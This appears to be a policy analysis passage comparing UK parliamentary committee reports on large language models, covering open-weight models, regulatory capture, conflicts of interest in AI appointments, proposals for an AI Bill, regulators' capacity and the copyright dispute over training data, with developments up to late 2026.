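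The peers did not forecast how small the gap would be. Raschka found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The gap is wider in cyber security. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open model, GLM-5.3, scored similarly to the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

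These gaps are roughly how long a government has to prepare after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model and before it appears in one that anyone can download. If the gap in cyber security stays the same, by about mid-2027 open models could match the hacking skills that OpenAI's newest models showed in the Institute's tests, and users of the open models would be able to remove the safeguards.

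The peers' doubts about a ban look better founded now than in 2024. Chinese companies make Kimi and GLM, so a British ban would restrict law-abiding British businesses without stopping the models' publication. The United States, which has far more influence over the market, also debated a ban in 2026 and decided against one, according to Mozilla.

### How capture happens

In 2023 the heads of leading AI companies asked governments to regulate them. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee in May that it was "essential" to develop regulations that encouraged safety. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that nobody could responsibly ignore such calls, but that firms with "an advantageous position" sometimes use regulation to defend it against newcomers. The committee did not explain how this might happen or recommend anything to prevent it.

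The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee described how regulatory capture might happen. Companies can lobby for rules that suit them. Officials who lack technical knowledge may rely on a small group of industry experts and may adopt their assumptions without meaning to favour them. A group that hears only one view can also stop questioning it. The resulting rules might, for example, require compliance work that a large company can afford and a start-up cannot.

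The peers called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". They cited reports that large technology firms were helping to pay the salaries of congressional staff working on AI in Washington. Rival lobbies had also formed, with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic leading the Frontier Model Forum, and Meta and IBM backing the AI Alliance, which favoured openness. The British evidence was mostly about the public sector's dependence on industry. Witnesses stressed that the public sector had little expertise and needed closer links with industry. The committee gave no example of a company shaping a British AI rule for its own benefit, but Britain had hardly any AI rules at the time.

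Several of the witnesses who warned about capture had interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz told the peers not to let large AI businesses form "a government-protected cartel" on the basis of "speculative claims of AI risk". It invests in start-ups and stood to gain if they faced fewer rules. OpenUK represents open technology, and the Open Markets Institute campaigns against monopolies. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge, who warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", is harder to discount because he was criticising the closed systems of big technology companies while holding a professorship named after DeepMind.

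Some critics went further and said that talk of catastrophe helped large developers by drawing attention away from copyright, bias and market power. The motive is plausible, but the warnings could still be true. Some of the starkest warnings the peers heard came from Stuart Russell, an academic. The developers' own evidence also fits poorly with the accusation. It supported the committee's view that a catastrophe was unlikely within three years, which companies trying to frighten ministers would probably not say.

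Whether safety rules help large developers depends mainly on which developers the rules cover. Requiring tests for only the most powerful models would burden the leading companies most, while requiring every developer to hold a licence would protect those companies from smaller rivals.

The peers wanted officials to measure how new policies and standards affected competition, and to appoint people to argue against a policy before ministers adopted it, a practice called red teaming. They also wanted officials to get more technical training and the government to publish proposed technical standards for consultation. These safeguards would work just as well against lobbying by Meta or Andreessen Horowitz as against lobbying by OpenAI, so no one has to decide whose motives are purer. Because they are also fairly cheap, they are worthwhile even though the evidence of capture was thin.

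### Ian Hogarth's investments

The two committees treated Ian Hogarth's appointment to lead the government's AI taskforce differently. The Commons committee welcomed it in August 2023 and asked for details of the taskforce's membership, terms of reference and first projects. It did not mention that Hogarth had invested in AI companies.

The peers asked about Hogarth's investments. In October 2023, four months after his appointment, Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, told them she had reviewed his holdings in detail and was "putting in place appropriate mitigations for each one". She and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures, but she would not publish it because it was commercially sensitive.

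The committee questioned Hogarth in public and Munby in private. It found "no suggestion of a link" between the investments, the appointment and the government's later turn towards safety, and it praised Hogarth for accepting a financial loss to enter public service. But it complained about secrecy, and wanted the government to publish the types of measures it was arranging for senior AI roles and to confirm within six months of the appointment that they were complete.

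The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) shows why the peers were right to ask. Four of his investments, in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI, fell directly within the taskforce's work. Hogarth sold the first three, along with a holding in Faculty that was outside the taskforce's scope, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. The department fixed the sale prices at their June 2023 value, so he could not profit if the taskforce's decisions raised the companies' value.

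Hogarth also agreed not to share confidential information with outside interests and to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had a stake in. He kept his job at the investment firm Plural but agreed to take no part in its decisions about companies within the Institute's scope.

These are strong protections. Selling the shares was particularly important because a chair can withdraw from a discussion of one contract but not from every discussion of AI safety. The department's account does not date the sales, so it does not show whether they would have met the peers' six-month deadline.

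### The government's replies on capture

Donelan's April 2024 response treated capture mainly as a matter of personal finances. New members of the Institute's research unit had to declare their interests, and the department would manage any conflicts. Baroness Stowell replied on 2 May that she was "disappointed" and that safeguards needed to "go beyond declaring interests". She also repeated the request to make competition an explicit aim and build it into the design and review of new policies.

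Two weeks later, Donelan answered that promoting competition in digital markets was already a core aim of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation. A bill then before Parliament would also give the CMA new powers over firms with entrenched market power. On paper, this largely met the peers' request on competition. On capture, Donelan said the government now had its own experts, including researchers from leading AI companies, "without compromising our impartiality". Hiring them makes officials less dependent on outside advice, but it does little to prevent groupthink if the new staff share their former employers' assumptions. Donelan did not promise red teaming or any of the peers' other safeguards.

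People have since also moved from government to AI companies. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* concerns the former prime minister's post at Anthropic, which had signed an agreement with the department in February 2025. A greater controversy followed in September 2026, when Anthropic gave a global lobbying role to Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI. Clifford intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI.

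The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had welcomed Hogarth's appointment without mentioning his investments. Now under Dame Chi Onwurah, it responded quickly this time. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), its letter to the AI minister, called it "a clear conflict of interest" for Clifford to work for Anthropic while leading ARIA, a public funder of AI research. Clifford resigned from ARIA within days. Anthropic had said that he would stay out of any ARIA business involving the company, but this was a much weaker protection than Hogarth's sale of shares, because Clifford would still have held both roles.

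The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked ministers to publish their assessment of the conflict and the measures they had agreed. The peers had asked for similar openness about senior AI appointments more than two years earlier.

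## Copyright and legislation

The Commons committee was more impatient for legislation, and the Lords committee for action on copyright. In August 2023 the MPs asked for an AI Bill within months, but five months later the peers advised against a major law on language models. The peers gave the government a deadline on copyright, when the MPs had done little more than describe the problem. By December 2026 Britain still had no general AI law, and ministers had not decided how copyright should apply to AI training.

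### The AI Bill

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee based its case for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" on the government's White Paper, which had anticipated a "due regard" duty that would legally oblige regulators to take account of the paper's five principles. The committee thought this commitment alone suggested a bill, to which ministers could add whatever else proved necessary. It also wanted a gap analysis of whether each regulator had the staff, money and legal powers to apply the principles. It warned that if Britain passed no new law for three years, the EU's AI Act could become "the de facto standard and be hard to displace".

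The remedy doesn't fit the warning very well. A due regard duty requires regulators to consider the principles, but they may decide that something else matters more, and it gives them no new power over AI companies. The EU's Act puts obligations on companies themselves, including foreign ones that sell in Europe, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. A British developer with European customers would have to comply with it regardless of Ofcom's duties. The bill might still have been worth passing, because a busy regulator is likely to put its legal duties first, but it would not have stopped the EU from setting the standard.

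Ministers declined to legislate immediately, replying in November 2023 that they wanted to learn about the models' capabilities and risks "rather than rushing to legislate". A month later Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the MPs that there would be no AI bill before the election, although "every Government will have to legislate eventually". But in February 2024 the government agreed to review gaps in regulators' powers. It also said it would legislate on the most capable models if voluntary measures and existing powers proved inadequate.

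By May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had moved close to that position. It wanted the next government to be ready to legislate, using published criteria such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. Its recommendations on legislation no longer included the due regard duty but kept the gap analysis. The committee wanted the next government to publish that analysis and pass any law it showed to be necessary as soon as possible after the election.

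The MPs did not explain why they treated a bill as urgent in August but as only a possibility the following May. The election had removed any chance of passing one quickly, and they had become less worried about European rules. But they missed the good opportunity an election offers to tell the next government exactly which bill to pass.

### The law that the peers advised against

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that "extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs" was not yet appropriate, because the technology was too new and uncertain and the risk of accidentally stifling innovation was too high.

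The Lords committee's witnesses disagreed about how soon to legislate. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, wanted governments to start early so that developers did not get a "free pass", and cited medicine and aviation as evidence that governments could regulate technical fields. The Glenlead Centre argued, much as the MPs had, that without a law Britain would become a "rule-taker" as businesses complied with stricter rules from abroad. Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries warned that rushed rules may be bad, but that a government that waits for harm may spend years trying to undo established business models.

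Coldicutt cited the progress of the Online Safety Act as a warning. She wanted the government to set a stronger direction instead, backed by measures to prevent harm. The peers reached a similar conclusion.

The MPs' call for a small law about regulators, covering all kinds of AI, appears compatible with the peers' rejection of a large law about one technology. The peers' inquiry excluded wider AI legislation, so they gave no view on the MPs' proposed bill.

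Several of the peers' other recommendations would also need legislation. They wanted compulsory safety tests, standard powers for the main regulators to obtain information about AI systems and audit them, and sanctions strong enough to deter "egregious wrongdoing". Together these measures would affect AI companies far more than a due regard duty would. The peers seem more reluctant to legislate than the MPs mainly because they stated their opposition to legislation in a separate conclusion and spread the new powers across later chapters.

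Both committees also thought the law on liability was unclear. Zoë Webster of BT told the peers that her company feared being held accountable for a model when it had "no idea what data it was trained on". The peers wanted the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to review who should be liable at each stage between developer and user. The MPs preferred guidance from government and regulators, with new legislation where appropriate so that the question was not left entirely to judges.

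### Regulators' staff, powers and money

The Lords committee's survey of ten regulators shows how much the White Paper required of some of them. The figures are full-time equivalent staff numbers from around the end of 2023.

| Regulator | AI governance specialists | Data and technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 0 | 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts |
| Information Commissioner's Office | 9 | No figure |
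| Equality and Human Rights Commission | 0 | 0 data scientists |
| Competition and Markets Authority | 0 | 9 data scientists, 3 data engineers, 20 technologists |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 1.5 | 2 data scientists |
| Ofqual (exams) | 0 | "A range of data experts" |
| Bank of England and Prudential Regulation Authority | 1.5 | 82 data scientists |
| Financial Conduct Authority | No figure | More than 75 data scientists |
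| Solicitors Regulation Authority | 0 | 3 data scientists |
| Advertising Standards Authority | 0 | 5 data scientists |

Six of the ten bodies had no AI governance specialists, but a body without specialists could still have staff doing the work. Ofcom counted none but had more than 20 people on related projects. The data scientists were concentrated in three bodies, and most of the Bank of England's worked on monetary policy or in its prudential arm, so not all of them were available to examine other people's AI.

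The regulators also lacked powers. In their replies to the peers, they repeatedly mentioned gaps in their ability to get information from developers. Their sanctions varied too, so the same fault in a language model might bring a heavy penalty in one sector and a light one in another. The Royal Academy of Engineering pointed out that no regulator was directly responsible for problems common to all sectors, such as accuracy and bias. The peers wanted regulators to be given standard powers at once, while the MPs wanted the gap analysis first.

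The MPs said more about money, calculating that an equal share of the government's £10 million for regulators came to about 0.0085 per cent of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. The comparison makes the sum look tiny but is a poor guide to what a regulator needs. At £70,000 each, a share would pay for about ten specialists for one year. That would be a big change for the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which wanted data scientists but could not afford them, but a small one for Ofcom.

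The MPs suggested an industry levy to supplement public money. This would work well for a body that depends on government grants, but Ofcom already collects fees from the companies it regulates and has to keep its spending under a Treasury limit. Dame Melanie Dawes, its chief executive, told the MPs that the limit had been flat in cash terms for many years. A levy would give Ofcom more to spend on AI only if the Treasury also raised the limit.

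### AI legislation since the 2024 election

Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the aim in softer language but named no bill, and none followed. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

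That month ministers took a narrower approach. AI minister Narayan told the Commons in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own technology. The minister promised a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and said the government would consider how its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. Ministers then proposed a new clause for the bill that, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

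In substance this is closer to what the peers wanted than to the MPs' due regard duty, because it would apply to the companies directly. But the government has not accepted the case for a dedicated AI law. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

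Reynolds fears that Britain would lose access to AI models if it legislated, whereas the MPs in 2023 feared that it would lose influence if it did not. His worry has some basis. Meta held back a new AI model from the EU in 2024 because of uncertainty about the EU's rules, and Britain is a smaller market, easier for companies to do without. The argument is weaker against a light law. A company might well leave Britain to avoid a licensing regime, but it seems very unlikely to leave because Ofcom had to have due regard to fairness. The argument is also awkward for a government that is seeking powers to inspect the same companies.

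Other parliamentary committees have since come to agree with much of what the peers proposed. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) listed the limits of regulatory action among the problems with existing protections. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, safety evidence before release and a "power to stop". The committee also thinks that the most capable models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks", much like the MPs' complaint of August 2023. The sector-by-sector approach that the Commons and Lords reports supported in 2023 and 2024 now has fewer supporters in Parliament.

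### The dispute over training data

Developers take much of their training text from websites, books and newspapers whose owners have not given permission. Software called a crawler collects the pages, and the developer converts them into billions of tokens. The finished model holds statistical patterns rather than the documents themselves, but the developer has usually made copies of the documents while building it.

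British law normally requires permission to copy a protected work, including by storing it electronically. The Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) includes an exception for text and data mining, meaning the computer analysis of large collections of material, but only for non-commercial research. In 2022 the same office proposed extending the exception to mining for any purpose, which would have let AI companies train on any work they could lawfully access, without buying a licence to do so. The creative industries objected, as did the Lords committee in an earlier report. The government withdrew the proposal in February 2023 and asked the office to negotiate a voluntary code between AI developers and rightsholders.

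The companies told the peers they were acting lawfully. Microsoft argued that copyright protects expression, not ideas, so mining public and lawfully accessed works should not need a licence. OpenAI said it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". Even if true, this shows only that the material is valuable, which is also why rightsholders want payment. Dan Conway of the Publishers Association replied that the models were infringing copyright on a massive scale, and that their output showed developers had used a database of pirated books.

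Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property researcher at Brunel University, thought that the existing exception for temporary copies was too narrow to cover language models. She also rejected the comparison between training a model and reading a book, because developers copy for commercial gain. In her view, copyright law should focus on why a developer copies a work, not how. This is an attractive principle for writing new law, but it proved a less reliable guide to how a court would apply existing law.

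### What each committee wanted on copyright

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was cautious in its interim report. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin of UK Music told the committee he had no evidence of AI companies asking his industry for licences. The report also quoted the Library and Archives Copyright Alliance, which regretted the loss of the wider exception and thought Britain would miss some of AI's benefits for research. The MPs noted that creative businesses hoped for a licensing framework, but went no further.

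The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did not think it fair for technology companies to use other people's work commercially "without permission or compensation". It accepted that the law was complex. It wanted the government to publish its view of whether copyright still protected rightsholders and, if there was major uncertainty, to set out options for changing the law. Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI and intellectual property, had preferred to wait for the courts. The committee thought waiting was impractical, because Rob Sherman of Meta expected the cases to take "a decade or more" and judges might decide them on narrow grounds.

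They gave the voluntary talks until spring 2024, after which ministers should prepare to settle the matter, with legislation if necessary. They also wanted:

- a way for rightsholders to check whether a developer had trained on their work
- developers to say whether a crawler was collecting material for AI training or for something else, such as a search engine
- large licensed datasets, so that obeying the law would be more practical

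The ability to check training data is the most important of these, because copyright is hard to enforce if its owner cannot find out whether anyone has infringed it. Google DeepMind said record-keeping on this scale would be technically challenging. PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters, answered that the companies had designed the product and should have built record-keeping into it.

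The peers did not choose between an opt-in system, under which a developer needs permission before using a work, and an opt-out system, under which it may use the work unless the owner objects. Getty Images told them that opting out reversed the basic principle of copyright, and Publishers' Licensing Services said it came too late for models already trained on the work. The peers asked only that creators be able to exercise their rights under whichever system the code adopted, perhaps hoping to keep both sides talking.

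Days after the Lords report, the government confirmed that the working group could not agree on a code. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then took a much stronger position than it had the previous summer. It thought a solution would inevitably involve a financial settlement for past infringements and a licensing framework, probably with a new authority to run it. It said the government should enforce a solution if the two sides would not agree to one voluntarily.

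The MPs' call for back payments goes further than the peers' recommendations, which did not include them. It also assumes too much, since no British court had found that training infringed copyright, and a company is unlikely to pay for infringements it denies. The peers' approach of establishing what the law is before deciding how to change it was better. The peers were also the first to want Parliament ready to act, while the MPs set no date.

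### Copyright law and policy since 2024

In a letter of 2 May 2024, Baroness Stowell called the government's record on copyright inadequate and getting worse. The new Labour government opened a consultation that December. Its preferred option was to allow commercial text and data mining unless rightsholders opted out, and to require more transparency from developers. This revived much of the plan that ministers had dropped in 2023. Of those who answered the online questionnaire, 88 per cent wanted developers to be required to get a licence in every case, and 3 per cent supported the government's option. Creators had more reason than most people to respond, so these figures do not measure public opinion, but they did show that ministers had not found a compromise.

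The argument moved to Parliament during the passage of the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill. Baroness Kidron, a film director and crossbench peer, led a campaign in the House of Lords to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they used. The Lords voted for versions of this requirement several times in 2025, and the Commons rejected them. Under the eventual compromise, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months, but did not require the companies to disclose the works they used.

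The courts have not settled the question either. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model was itself an illegal copy brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025 because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures.

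So how and where a company copies can matter a great deal, contrary to Bosher's principle. The peers, however, were right to warn about narrow grounds. After nearly three years of litigation, the court did not decide whether training a model in Britain without a licence is lawful. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, but the appeal can resolve only part of the dispute, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests.

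On 18 March 2026 the government announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option, but it has not chosen another. In October Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to the minister for creative industries. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she complained that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take. She also asked which minister was now responsible and what had happened to a consultation on digital replicas of people's voices and faces, which was due that summer.

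Rightsholders have therefore stopped a change they opposed but have not secured the one they wanted. A market in licences is emerging, which counts against the IP Federation's claim to the peers that licensing was not feasible for large-scale AI. But creators still have no general right to find out whether a developer has used their work. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty of disclosure. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at "best practice on input transparency" as part of a wider review.

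Baroness Keeley, who succeeded Baroness Stowell as chair of the Lords committee in 2025, was still urging the government to protect musicians in 2026, more than two years after the peers' deadline for resolving the dispute had passed. She did so in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026), an article for *Rolling Stone UK*.
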